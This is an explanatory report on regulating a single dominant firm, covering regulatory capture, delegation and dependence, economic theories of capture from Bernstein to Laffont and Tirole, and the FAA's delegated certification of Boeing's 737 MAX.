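# Regulating a single dominant firm: capture, delegation and the regulator's dependence on the firm

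## What changes when a regulator has only one firm to oversee

A regulator is a public body with the legal power to set rules for an industry, check whether firms follow them and penalise those that don't. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft design may carry passengers in the United States. Most regulators oversee many firms, but a few oversee an industry dominated by one, such as the only domestic builder of large airliners or the only operator of a country's nuclear reactors. Such a regulator has to judge a product that nobody outside the firm fully understands, with no comparable firm to consult.

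A second maker helps a regulator check what the first one says. When a firm claims that a safety feature would be ruinously expensive, the regulator can look up what a competitor paid for it. Competitors also complain about each other, often in good technical detail, and they employ engineers who can recognise a bad argument and have no reason to keep quiet about it.

The philosopher John Hardwig gave a general account of why this matters. On his account, outsiders can reasonably rely on experts they cannot check, because experts work among peers who cross-examine them. When the peers agree, outsiders have indirect evidence that a question is settled. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, takes up this account and argues that the most advanced AI breaks the conditions for this kind of trust. A sole manufacturer weakens those conditions in a more ordinary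 way, because its engineers argue only inside the firm, however fiercely they do it.

Competition doesn't remove the difficulty, though. *Watching the Watchmaker*, the sociologist Downer's (2009) study of how the FAA certifies new designs, and *Trust and technology* both argue that regulators of high technology face a barrier that diligence alone cannot remove. Judging an aircraft takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and can never fully write down. So the regulator hands technical questions to people who have that knowledge and concentrates on deciding whether to trust them. If this is right, every aviation regulator is partly a judge of character, and one that oversees a single manufacturer has less to judge by and no other manufacturer to turn to if its trust is misplaced.

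### The terms

A *dominant firm* supplies all or nearly all of a market. The local electricity company is the everyday example. Payne, in *Private (Utility) Regulators*, describes the bargain behind it: the government grants a monopoly, and the company accepts close oversight in return. (Payne thinks the American version of this bargain has served the public badly.)

A *national champion* is a firm that the state wants to succeed for economic, security or prestige reasons, and often also regulates. British Steel was one. The British government created it in 1967 by buying and merging the country's fourteen largest steel companies (OECD, *Industrial Policy and the Promotion of Domestic Industry*, 2018). A firm can be dominant without being a national champion, but it is often both, and its regulator then belongs to a government that wants it to do well. Brazil's Ministry of Aeronautics held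 most of the regulatory responsibilities while also tilting the home market in favour of Embraer, the aircraft maker that the state had founded in 1969.

*Information asymmetry* means that the firm knows more than the regulator about its costs, technology or risks. A water company, for example, knows what it costs to replace a mile of pipe, but the regulator has to rely on the figure the company reports. Economists usually treat this as a problem of disclosure and assume that the regulator could make sense of the facts once it had them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* distinguishes between lacking information and being unable to understand it. This distinction is also useful for older technologies, because a regulator can have all of a firm's files and still be unable to tell whether a design is sound.

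*Regulator dependence* means that a regulator cannot do its job without data, expertise or cooperation that only the regulated firm can supply. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* gives the example of a corporation whose own chemists and researchers are almost the only people who know its subject well enough to advise on it, and describes this as an expertise monopoly. A firm can have an expertise monopoly without having a monopoly in its product market.

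*Delegation* is a legal arrangement in which the firm's employees carry out checks or issue approvals on the regulator's behalf. For example, the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that an aircraft maker may approve certain changes to its own designs under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. A team of FAA engineers and inspectors oversees the work.

*Regulatory capture* is the most contested of these terms. Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines it as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. The usual example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up in 1887 to control railroad prices. According to *Capture of independent sectoral regulators* (2013), by the think tank Policy Exchange, the railroads secured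 the appointment of a chairman who had been a lawyer for railroad clients, and the commission was soon coordinating their cartel. An 1892 letter in which another lawyer, Richard Olney, assured a railroad president that the commission could be made useful to the railroads is often cited as evidence. Carpenter and Moss point out, however, that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

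They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture makes regulation less beneficial but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Strong capture does so much harm that the public would gain if the government scrapped the rules, or replaced both the policy and the agency.

Hempling (2014), writing in *Regulatory Capture* as an adviser to American utility commissions, defines capture by the regulator's attitude rather than the firm's intent. A captured official is one whom the company persuades because of who it is, whatever the merits of its argument. Hempling classes bribes and threats separately, as corruption. This view has some merit, because regulatory staff have to talk to the industry constantly to get the information they need, and Policy Exchange observes that people tend to drift towards the views of those they meet every day. This drift is usually called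 *cultural capture*, in which regulators come to share the firm's view of the world through identity, status and personal ties. But if a passive or incurious regulator counts as captured whatever the firm did, the term covers nearly every kind of regulatory failure and is too broad to explain any of them. Carpenter and Moss's definition is harder to satisfy and more useful for comparing cases.

### Delegation, dependence and capture

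People who write about powerful firms often confuse capture, delegation and dependence. A regulator that lets a company inspect itself, or has to ask the company for its numbers, may be captured, but showing that takes further evidence.

Legislatures usually choose delegation openly. Congress wrote the FAA's power to delegate into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The first American scheme to delegate to whole organisations, and not just individuals, was meant to use manufacturers' experience, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). The FAA says it delegates because it lacks the staff to do everything, and because handing over routine tasks frees its own people for safety-critical questions and new technology. It remains responsible for supervising those who act on its behalf. A regulator can delegate for these reasons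 without the firm having swayed anyone's judgement. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) even recommends delegation to regulated firms, provided that it is neither wholesale nor unconditional and that the government can credibly threaten to step in. The main concern is whether the regulator could take the work back. An agency that has delegated for thirty years and no longer employs anyone who has done the job has lost most of its ability to do so, even though it still has the legal right.

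A regulator can fine a company, sue it and denounce it in public, and still depend on its measurements to write the next rule. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models an agency that can learn about its field only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the field grows more complex, outcomes in the model tilt further towards what the firm wants, even if nobody bribes or charms the agency. The model also finds that when the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use that effort against it. A hostile regulator may therefore learn less.

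Each of these conditions can feed the others. A dependent regulator has good reason to delegate, and both dependence and delegation bring its staff into daily contact with the firm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources all make capture more likely, and notes that lawmakers who know they are ignorant turn for help to dominant companies that have a stake in the answer. The distinctions still matter because the remedies conflict. If a firm has captured its regulator through jobs and friendships, it makes sense to restrict the *revolving door*, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. If the regulator instead lacks expertise, the same restriction cuts off its main supply of people who know the technology. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a study of the rules that protect the American power grid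 from cyberattack, argues that the habit of framing such problems as capture has limited our understanding of where expertise comes from.

### Four questions

To see how far a regulator can stand on its own, it helps to put the same questions to every case:

1. What can the regulator find out without the firm?
2. Who makes the technical judgement?
3. What can the regulator compare the firm with?
4. Can the regulator credibly stop the firm?

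Regulators depend on firms for information to different degrees. An inspector who takes her own readings at a reactor's fence is in a stronger position than one who can demand the operator's logs and check them for consistency, and one who reads a summary that the operator chose to send is in the weakest position. The range of topics matters as much as the quality of the data, because a regulator may have accurate answers to the questions it asks but never think to ask others. Policy Exchange suggests that close contact with a firm may mostly affect which issues a regulator looks at, and that this is harder to spot than a biased decision. Hempling describes this effect in utility commissions, where a company's application has a statutory deadline and the agency's own investigations have none, so the company's concerns take up the agency's time.

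The name on a certificate is a poor guide to who made the technical judgement. The official who signs may have worked through the analysis, or may have checked only that somebody did. The sociologists Collins and Evans distinguish *interactional* expertise, which is enough to talk credibly with the people who build a thing, from *contributory* expertise, which is enough to help build it. Interactional expertise lets a regulator ask awkward questions and notice evasive answers, but it may not be enough to tell the firm's engineers that they are wrong when they all agree that they are right.

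Contributory expertise is expensive, and a regulator that trains its own experts may not keep them. Hempling reports that American utility commissions ask for few credentials, pay correspondingly low salaries, and lose talented staff to the regulated companies after training them at public expense, while fewer people move the other way. When there is only one firm, it may be the only other employer in the country that wants such people.

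A *comparator* is another firm whose costs or safety record the regulator can use to judge the firm it oversees. Even one may be very useful. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a single competitive firm can change the conduct of an entire industry, and they note that large private buyers sometimes subsidise a second supplier to avoid depending on the first. Because these buyers are spending their own money, this is fairly good evidence that a second firm is valuable. The argument is more about competition than supervision, though, and a rival is not always a useful comparator. A regulator can also compare firms that aren't rivals, such as the leaks of two water companies at opposite ends of a country. If there is no other firm at home, the regulator may be able to use a foreign one, or the firm's own past record, though that record only shows whether the firm is getting better or worse.

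To stop the firm, a regulator needs both the legal power and the willingness to use it. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the criminologist Braithwaite discusses agencies whose only real power is to withdraw a licence, for example by taking a television station off the air. This sanction is so drastic that using it would be politically unacceptable and unfair for all but the most extraordinary offences, and the firm knows this. He proposes an "enforcement pyramid" that starts with persuasion and escalates to a warning letter, civil and criminal penalties, and finally loss of the licence. The intermediate steps give the regulator threats it might actually carry out. A *hold point*, a stage that a project may not pass without the regulator's explicit approval, can serve a similar purpose because it halts one piece of work while the rest of the business continues.

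Powers can still matter when a regulator rarely uses them. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law and found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. He suggests that strong enough powers may let a regulator rely on persuasion, although he adds that the data could not show how well these agencies achieved their goals.

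Revoking a firm's licence, the sanction at the top of the enforcement pyramid, is a weak threat when there is only one firm. Revoking the licence of one airline among ten would inconvenience its passengers, but revoking that of the only electricity company would cut off the power unless someone else could take over the wires. When Hempling raised with a state commission the possibility of replacing an obstructive utility, the reply was "If we tried that, we'd all lose our jobs." Even if a firm is too important to close, though, someone else may be able to run parts of it. Hawaii, Maine, Oregon and Vermont have all taken energy efficiency away from the traditional utility and given it to an independent body chosen by competition.

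National champions are even harder to stop, because the government would be acting against its own project. The OECD warns that policies that favour champions are especially vulnerable to capture, since large incumbents have the resources and knowledge to distort them. It cites a statistical study of 32 countries in which such policies were associated with markedly more corruption, but concedes that cross-country comparisons have well-known weaknesses.

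### Why near-monopolies still count as evidence

Few real regulators of a dominant firm have only that firm to oversee. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, but it competes worldwide with the European firm Airbus, whose aircraft the FAA also has to assess before American airlines can fly them. Japan had several regional electricity companies with nuclear plants. American housing finance had two very large firms, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought home loans from lenders. Even AT&T, which dominated American telephone service for decades, operated alongside many small independent companies.

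These cases are informative because the number of firms on paper matters less than the number a regulator can use for comparison or as a replacement. Japan's utilities served separate territories and shared an interest in public acceptance of nuclear power, so none had much reason to expose another's mistakes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in the same business and depended on the same housing market. Comparing them might show which was more careless, but not whether both were at risk of the same failure. A foreign rival is of little use to a government that wants a domestic manufacturer to survive. Losing an alternative is unlikely to have helped a regulator that already lacked independent knowledge or did not dare to stop a firm.

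One weakness in that inference is that rivals also press each other to hurry and give a government a reason to take its own firm's side. A true monopolist might have more time for safety, so competition could have caused some of the failures of near-monopolies, and each case has to be checked for this.

The successes are less likely than the failures to carry over to an industry with one firm. A method that worked because the regulator could study a foreign design or a neighbouring company's costs may not work where there is neither. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right about how much difference one competitor makes, going from two firms to one could also matter much more than going from five to two, and evidence from industries with two firms can't measure that difference. The purpose of the regulation matters too, because regulators get new figures on prices and leaks every year, whereas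 major accidents are so rare that even a regulator with a dozen firms may have little to compare until one of them has a disaster.

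## Economic theories of capture applied to one firm

Few industries have gone from two firms to one while everything else stayed the same, so researchers have to rely mostly on theory to work out how that change affects a regulator. The main theories of capture, which date from the 1950s onwards, disagree about how much the number of firms matters, and in some, a single firm has less power than one might expect.

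The number of firms matters little in the earliest of these theories. The political scientist Bernstein (1955) described a life cycle of regulatory agencies in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. Public anger at an industry builds until the legislature creates an agency. The young agency is aggressive but inexperienced, and it faces well-organised opponents. The public then assumes that somebody has dealt with the problem and loses interest. The mature agency settles into routine and learns to get on with the industry, which is almost the only group still paying attention to it. This stage looks a lot like cultural capture. In old age the agency mostly protects the industry's existing arrangements.

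Bernstein's life cycle does not depend on how many firms an agency regulates. An agency might age faster with a single firm, because one with many firms still hears them disagree after the public loses interest, but Bernstein did not test this extension of his idea. The decline may not be inevitable. Weingast (1978) tested the life cycle against a rival model in which a captured agency can recover. If recovery is possible, who monitors an agency probably matters more than its age.

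### Who pays to win a lax rule

The economist Mancur Olson gave group size a much larger role in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each gets the benefit whether or not they contribute, which is known as the free-rider problem. In a passage that the political scientist Ostrom quotes, Olson made exceptions for coercion and similar devices, and for cases where "the number of individuals in a group is quite small".

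Suppose that a lax safety rule is worth 100 to an industry and costs 30 in lobbying to win. If the industry consists of five equal firms, each gains 20 from the rule. A firm that paid for the whole campaign would lose 10, so none pays alone. They could split the bill, so that each pays 6 and keeps 14, but each firm would do better if the other four paid. A firm that is the whole industry has no others to leave the bill to, so it pays 30 and keeps 70.

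| Number of equal firms | Gain to each from the lax rule | Net result for a firm that pays the whole 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | −10 |
| 4 | 25 | −5 |
| 3 | 33 | +3 |
| 2 | 50 | +20 |
| 1 | 100 | +70 |

Political advantage grows more gradually than the comparison between five firms and one suggests. Any firm that receives more than 30% of the benefit would pay for this campaign even if its rivals contributed nothing. Lecture notes from UC San Diego give concentrated industries as an example of what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which the members that gain most may provide the benefit for everyone. A firm with 80% of the market would keep 50 after paying the full cost, so it has most of a monopolist's political advantage. With two or three large firms, each might still hold back in the hope that another will pay.

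Customers are just as scattered whether they buy from one firm or from five. If the lax rule costs ten million customers $12 each, they lose $120 million in total, more than the industry gains, but no customer will spend a week fighting over $12.

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) extended this reasoning into a general account of regulation. Industries want things that only the state can give them, and they offer political parties votes and resources in return. His best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which benefits from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter on *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers have associated the article with the idea ever since.

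Stigler listed four things that an industry may want: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and officially fixed prices. A sole supplier has little need for fixed prices, because no competitor is undercutting it, so barriers against rivals are worth more to it. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He thought most industries prefer such barriers to subsidies, because new entrants would take a share of the subsidies. He thought only an industry whose supply cannot easily expand would prefer subsidies. By this reasoning, a monopolist whose technology is very hard to copy should mostly ask for subsidies.

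Stigler also thought that politics limits what an industry can get. Small firms, for example, have more influence in politics than in the market. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. A monopolist doesn't have to share with small firms, but it may still face organised outsiders. Stigler found some evidence of this in state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back competition from trucks. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the railroads' hauls were long enough that trucks took little of their business. The railroads' influence therefore depended partly on whether another powerful group opposed them. A monopolist that sells to a few large companies may face similar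 opposition from its customers.

The evidence that concentration itself brings power is weaker. Stigler suggested only as a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can invest more in a campaign for legislation. He also observed that the political party does the organising in an industry as dispersed as agriculture, so having many members need not prevent an industry from gaining influence. His statistics on when American states began to license various occupations gave weak support, and more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, which seems fair, at least for the words "as a rule".

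### Why officials may side with a monopolist's customers

In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the economist Sam Peltzman predicted that officials would set a price below the monopoly level because they want support from customers as well as producers. If M is an official's political support, p the price and π the industry's profit, the official raises the price until the support lost among customers, −∂M/∂p, equals the support gained from the industry, (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp). At the price a monopolist would choose, dπ/dp is zero because profit is at its peak, so a small price cut costs the firm almost nothing and pleases every customer.

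If a product costs nothing to make and people buy 100 − p units at price p, a monopolist charges 50 and earns 2,500. If a regulator lowers the price to 45, the firm loses 25 and its customers gain about 263. In a fully competitive industry, the same product sells for zero, and raising the price to 5 gives producers 475 and costs customers about 488. An official can therefore please a monopolist's customers while taking little from the firm, and can please competitive producers by giving them nearly as much as customers lose. Peltzman expected politicians to find regulation most attractive at these two extremes.

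This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that a single firm always gets its way, but it applies better to prices than to safety. Customers see a price on every bill, but they may not learn about a lax safety rule until there is an accident, and until then an official loses hardly any support by allowing it.

A dominant firm may not want lax rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Peltzman's later point that even rules with real benefits for health or safety can reduce competition. Large drug companies are far better able than small innovators to bear the cost of proving that a new medicine works, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. So regulation may partly explain why an industry has so few firms.

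### Paying the regulator to report

In these theories, the regulator is hard to distinguish from an arm of the politicians. Laffont and Tirole separated the two in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, final version 1991). Their model has a legislature that wants to serve the public, a regulator that investigates on its behalf, and a firm with a natural monopoly.

The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. Its managers can reduce costs further by working harder, but nobody outside can observe their effort. The legislature sees only the final bill and the quantity produced. If it offered just enough for a low-cost firm, a high-cost firm would refuse to operate, and the main version of the model assumes that the country cannot do without the product. The legislature therefore has to offer enough to keep a high-cost firm operating. A low-cost firm can then pass itself off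 as a high-cost one, work less hard and be paid more than it needs. Economists call this excess, here assumed to be 100, an information rent.

The regulator sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and claim to have found nothing. When costs are high, the firm has no reason to want the proof hidden, since it earns no rent either way. When costs are low, the firm would lose 100 in rent if the regulator reported the proof, so it would be willing to pay up to 100 for the regulator's silence.

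In Laffont and Tirole's account, this money usually stands for favours rather than cash. The firm may offer the prospect of a job, cultivate a friendship, refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help elected officials who have influence over the agency. Such favours are worth less to the official than they cost the firm, because they carry legal risks, most people prefer cash to favours in kind, and the official may care about public service. If 40% of the value is lost, favours that cost the firm 100 are worth 60 to the official.

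The legislature can therefore keep the regulator honest by paying at least 60 extra for proof of low costs. If it paid only 50, the firm could spend 90 to deliver favours worth 54 and still be 10 better off. At 60, the firm would have to give up its entire rent of 100 just to match the reward. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, use a simpler version of the model with the condition (1 + θ)s ≥ rent, where s is the reward and 1 + θ is what the firm must spend to deliver one unit of value. Here 1 + θ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the minimum reward is again 60.

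The legislature comes out ahead if it pays the regulator 60 to recover 100 from the firm. Armstrong and Sappington show that the reward is worth paying whenever the legislature cares at least as much about the regulator's income as about the firm's. Restrictions on gifts and job moves can lower the reward needed by reducing how much of what the firm offers reaches the regulator. If 80% of the value were lost on the way, a reward of 20 would be enough, but if only 10% were lost, the legislature would have to pay 90. Few agencies pay staff for each discovery, so the reward would usually have to come through budgets, promotions or reputation, and it's not obvious that these add up to 60.

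The legislature can also reduce what the firm gains from the regulator's silence. A low-cost firm profits greatly from being mistaken for a high-cost one under a fixed-price contract, because it keeps every dollar it saves, but it gains little under a cost-plus contract, because the government reimburses only its actual costs. If the legislature moves part of the way towards cost-plus and the rent falls to 50, the necessary reward falls to 30. However, a firm that really does have high costs then has less reason to reduce them, and its customers pay more. In the model, the legislature accepts some of this waste whenever the regulator reports nothing. Oddly, this leaves a low-cost firm with a smaller rent than it would have had if it could not influence the regulator.

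Laffont and Tirole wrote about costs, but the same reasoning should apply to safety. A firm that knows of a defect gains if the proof stays hidden. A government could reduce that gain by sharing the cost of repairs, but this would also weaken the firm's reason to avoid defects.

Laffont and Tirole's model doesn't compare one firm with several, since its firm is already a monopoly (or an industry that acts as one), but it still bears on the comparison. They consider a legislature that can do without the firm and will let it operate only if its costs are low. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by pretending its costs are high, so it earns no rent and has no reason to buy the regulator's silence. They find that this policy becomes more attractive as interest groups become more powerful, but a government cannot use it when the firm is the only supplier of something essential.

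The other feature is that the legislature learns about the firm's technology only through the regulator. A second firm with similar costs would give the legislature another source, which is the idea behind yardstick competition. Armstrong and Sappington show that even an imprecise independent signal can eliminate the rent if the firm is indifferent to risk and the government can impose very large penalties. Neither condition is likely to hold fully, but any outside signal lowers the value of the regulator's silence below the full 100 it is worth without one.

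A single firm may also find it easier to make its promises believable. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, observe that a firm cannot sign a contract to reward a friendly official, who may doubt that the reward will come. If the firm openly hires a friendly official, later officials learn that it rewards friendly treatment. A sole firm will deal with all of those later officials, so it has a strong reason to build this reputation.

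### When the firm supplies the evidence

The reward of 60 works because the regulator's proof is genuine and the legislature can recognise it. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, drop this assumption. In their model, the regulator must spend money to estimate the firm's costs, and the legislature can see that it has received an estimate but not how good it is. The firm offers the regulator a less accurate estimate for free. The regulator passes it on, collects its payment and saves the cost of producing its own. The firm also gains, because a less accurate estimate leaves it a larger rent. This happens without a bribe, and a simple bonus for delivering reports would reward the regulator for passing on the firm's estimate.

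This comes close to regulator dependence, and I expect it to be more common than capture involving favours. In Agrell and Gautier's example, the American workplace safety agency relied on industry consultants when it regulated vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, in 1974. The consultants estimated that compliance would cost $1 billion, but it actually cost between about $228 million and $278 million.

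An industry can shape its own regulation even when no single firm dominates it. Sweden has 180 electricity distributors, and in 2001 its regulator endorsed service quality rules that their trade association had written. When Parliament later pressed for independent regulation, the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on the structure and amounts in the industry's rules.

### Rivals as informants and as allies

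The Swedish case shows why regulating several firms is not necessarily safer than regulating one. The firms can overcome Olson's collective action problem by forming an association that charges dues and lobbies for them, and they can then give the regulator a single agreed set of figures. Agrell and Gautier cite work suggesting that competing sources of information may reduce distortion, but this depends on the sources having different interests.

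Whether rivals inform on each other depends on who gains from the favour. In the example of the lax rule, all five firms gain 20, so none has a reason to tell the regulator that the rule is dangerous. If one firm instead seeks an exemption that would cost each of its four rivals 15, none of them would pay 30 for a campaign against it, but all four might write to the regulator, which costs almost nothing. Competitors are therefore a fairly good check on favours to one firm but a poor one on favours to the whole industry, and a monopolist has no competitors to report either kind.

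A monopolist is easier to watch than an industry of many firms. Journalists and legislators have one set of accounts to read and one chief executive to summon, and after an accident the firm cannot blame a competitor. In an industry of fifty firms, a bad one can go unnoticed for years. This visibility helps most with things that outsiders can understand, such as prices and delays, and much less when only the firm's engineers can tell whether a design is sound.

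Outside groups may also watch the firm, but in Laffont and Tirole's model a better-organised environmental group can make an essential firm richer. Suppose that producing more causes more pollution. When the regulator reports nothing, the legislature weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs, and the firm produces less. An environmental group may therefore prefer the regulator's silence, just as the firm does. To make silence less attractive to the group, the legislature lets the firm produce more when the regulator reports nothing. Stronger incentives to cut costs are worthwhile at the higher output, and these increase the firm's rent. This result depends on the group using its influence only to keep information hidden. Laffont and Tirole accept that groups which bring in information of their own may do good, and in a companion paper they study public hearings as a way for such groups to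 challenge a regulator that sides with the industry.

### Splitting supervision between two regulators

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued for having two regulators even when there can be only one firm. As Armstrong and Sappington summarise it, each regulator observes a separate aspect of the firm's performance, which makes collusion easier to prevent. A single regulator that knows everything can hide everything for the firm. When the information is split, each regulator can hide only its own part, so the firm may pay one for its silence and still lose the rent when the other reports.

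A simpler arrangement, in which both regulators can find the same proof, shows how much this might save. Suppose the legislature pays 60 to whichever regulator reports first. To keep both quiet, the firm must give each of them favours worth 60, which costs it 200 in total to protect a rent of 100. The legislature could cut the reward to 30, because matching it for both regulators would still cost the firm the whole rent. The saving disappears if the two regulators can make a binding agreement to stay silent and share what the firm pays them. Armstrong and Sappington also mention earlier work by Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in which an honest regulator can observe that another is corrupt and expose it.

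Splitting supervision has practical drawbacks that these models mostly leave out. Two agencies need two sets of staff, and they may repeat each other's inspections or give the firm conflicting orders. They may also neglect a problem that falls under both their remits because each assumes the other is handling it. When there is only one firm to regulate, both agencies recruit from the same small pool of experts, many of whom already work for that firm. And if both rely on data the firm has prepared, they can reach the same wrong conclusion.

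## The FAA and Boeing: letting the manufacturer certify its own aircraft

The FAA issues a type certificate to approve an airliner's design. At the end of production, it issues an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, confirming that the aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate. Boeing employees do much of the work for both certificates on the FAA's behalf. Critics had objected to this for decades before two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

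### From individual designees to the ODA

Section 44702(d) of Title 49, the part of American federal law that covers transport, lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified private persons. Downer traces the practice to the 1920s, before the agency existed. For most of its history the FAA delegated to individuals. Those who assessed designs were Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs), usually senior engineers with 15 to 20 years' experience who worked on the aircraft they assessed. The manufacturer nominated and paid them, but the FAA appointed and trained them, and each had a regular contact on the agency's staff.

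The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme in 2005 and finished introducing it in 2009. Under the programme, the FAA now delegates its authority to the company, which chooses the people who exercise it. Boeing appoints and manages a unit of about 1,500 employees who act for the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

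The change also put Boeing managers and advisers between the unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly because the FAA wanted its specialists to receive fewer enquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that Boeing's procedures kept unit members from raising concerns freely with the agency. A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that DERs knew "we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide matters as the FAA would.

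This may make the old system look better than it was. In one case the House committee describes, the FAA took more than three years to drop a DER whose work had worried it, and it has rarely removed anyone. Delegation was also heavy before the ODA. Downer cites a 1993 estimate by government auditors that DERs handled 90 to 95% of the FAA's regulatory activities. The ODA's more important effect was probably to make it harder for a worried engineer to reach the FAA.

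### Why the FAA judges the engineers

Downer argues that regulators cannot fully judge advanced technology, starting with an apparently simple test of whether a new engine can withstand birds. Testers run the engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, which on most modern engines is the leading edge of a fan blade but on some may be the blade's root or tip. A faster bird is not always a harder test, because speed changes how much of the bird each blade slices off and where the stress falls. The FAA settled on 200 knots. The pilots' union doubted its reasoning and pointed out that airliners may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. Even this single requirement, for one test of one aircraft part, draws on materials science, statistics and ornithology, and experts in each field have to use judgement.

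FAA staff cannot make all certification judgements themselves. In 1989 an internal review found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification work on the flight management system of Boeing's 747-400. Its staff did not know the system well enough to suggest tests or verify that it met the rules. Branches working on advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of their test plans, while those working with familiar technology such as aircraft structures delegated the least. This is nearly the opposite of the FAA's stated policy of delegating routine work and keeping the most critical areas for itself.

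Downer argues that the FAA copes by turning a technical problem into a social one. Its staff cannot check every calculation, but they can find out which engineers are careful, which care mostly about promotion, and what their colleagues think of them. They learn much of this from gossip in their constant conversations with designees. Downer calls this "second-order regulation" and finds it in other industries. For example, a British oil regulator described asking contractors not to replace key people without consulting the regulator.

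Downer published this in 2009 and was mostly describing DERs. If he is right that the FAA learns by judging people, it needs to meet them, so the ODA's layer of managers weakened the part of the old system that made delegation defensible.

Defenders of delegation usually argue that the manufacturer and the regulator want the same thing, since crashes are bad for business. Downer finds this credible up to a point. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s damaged the DC-10's reputation, airlines cancelled their options to buy it, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. But manufacturers stake enormous sums on each new design, which may affect how much risk they accept. An engineer who helped build a system is also unlikely to be its most impartial judge. And if self-interest were enough to ensure safety, the public would not need the FAA to certify aircraft.

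### How the 737 MAX won its certificate

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020). Boeing asked for an amended type certificate, which treats an aircraft as a new version of an existing one. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967.

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was selling a rival, the A320neo. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so an FAA decision requiring the training could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Competition therefore contributed to what followed, and a true monopolist would not have faced quite the same pressure.

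The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position relative to the wing, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It detected the nose's position with an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

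In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 Max's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that these included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The Joint Authorities team found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too. The share of tasks delegated is a crude measure, since some tasks matter far more than others, but the FAA's own policy would have had it keep the MCAS work.

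The House committee's account of what Boeing knew about MCAS and its sensors, and how much of it reached the FAA, comes mostly from Boeing's own emails and documents:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | House staff found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although at least four unit members knew |
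| June 2013 | Employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system | A unit member agreed to the plan; House staff found no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that also worked at lower speeds | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices that oversaw Boeing and reviewed pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The unit member did not tell the FAA |
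| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to an event like the one in the 2012 simulator test within four seconds.

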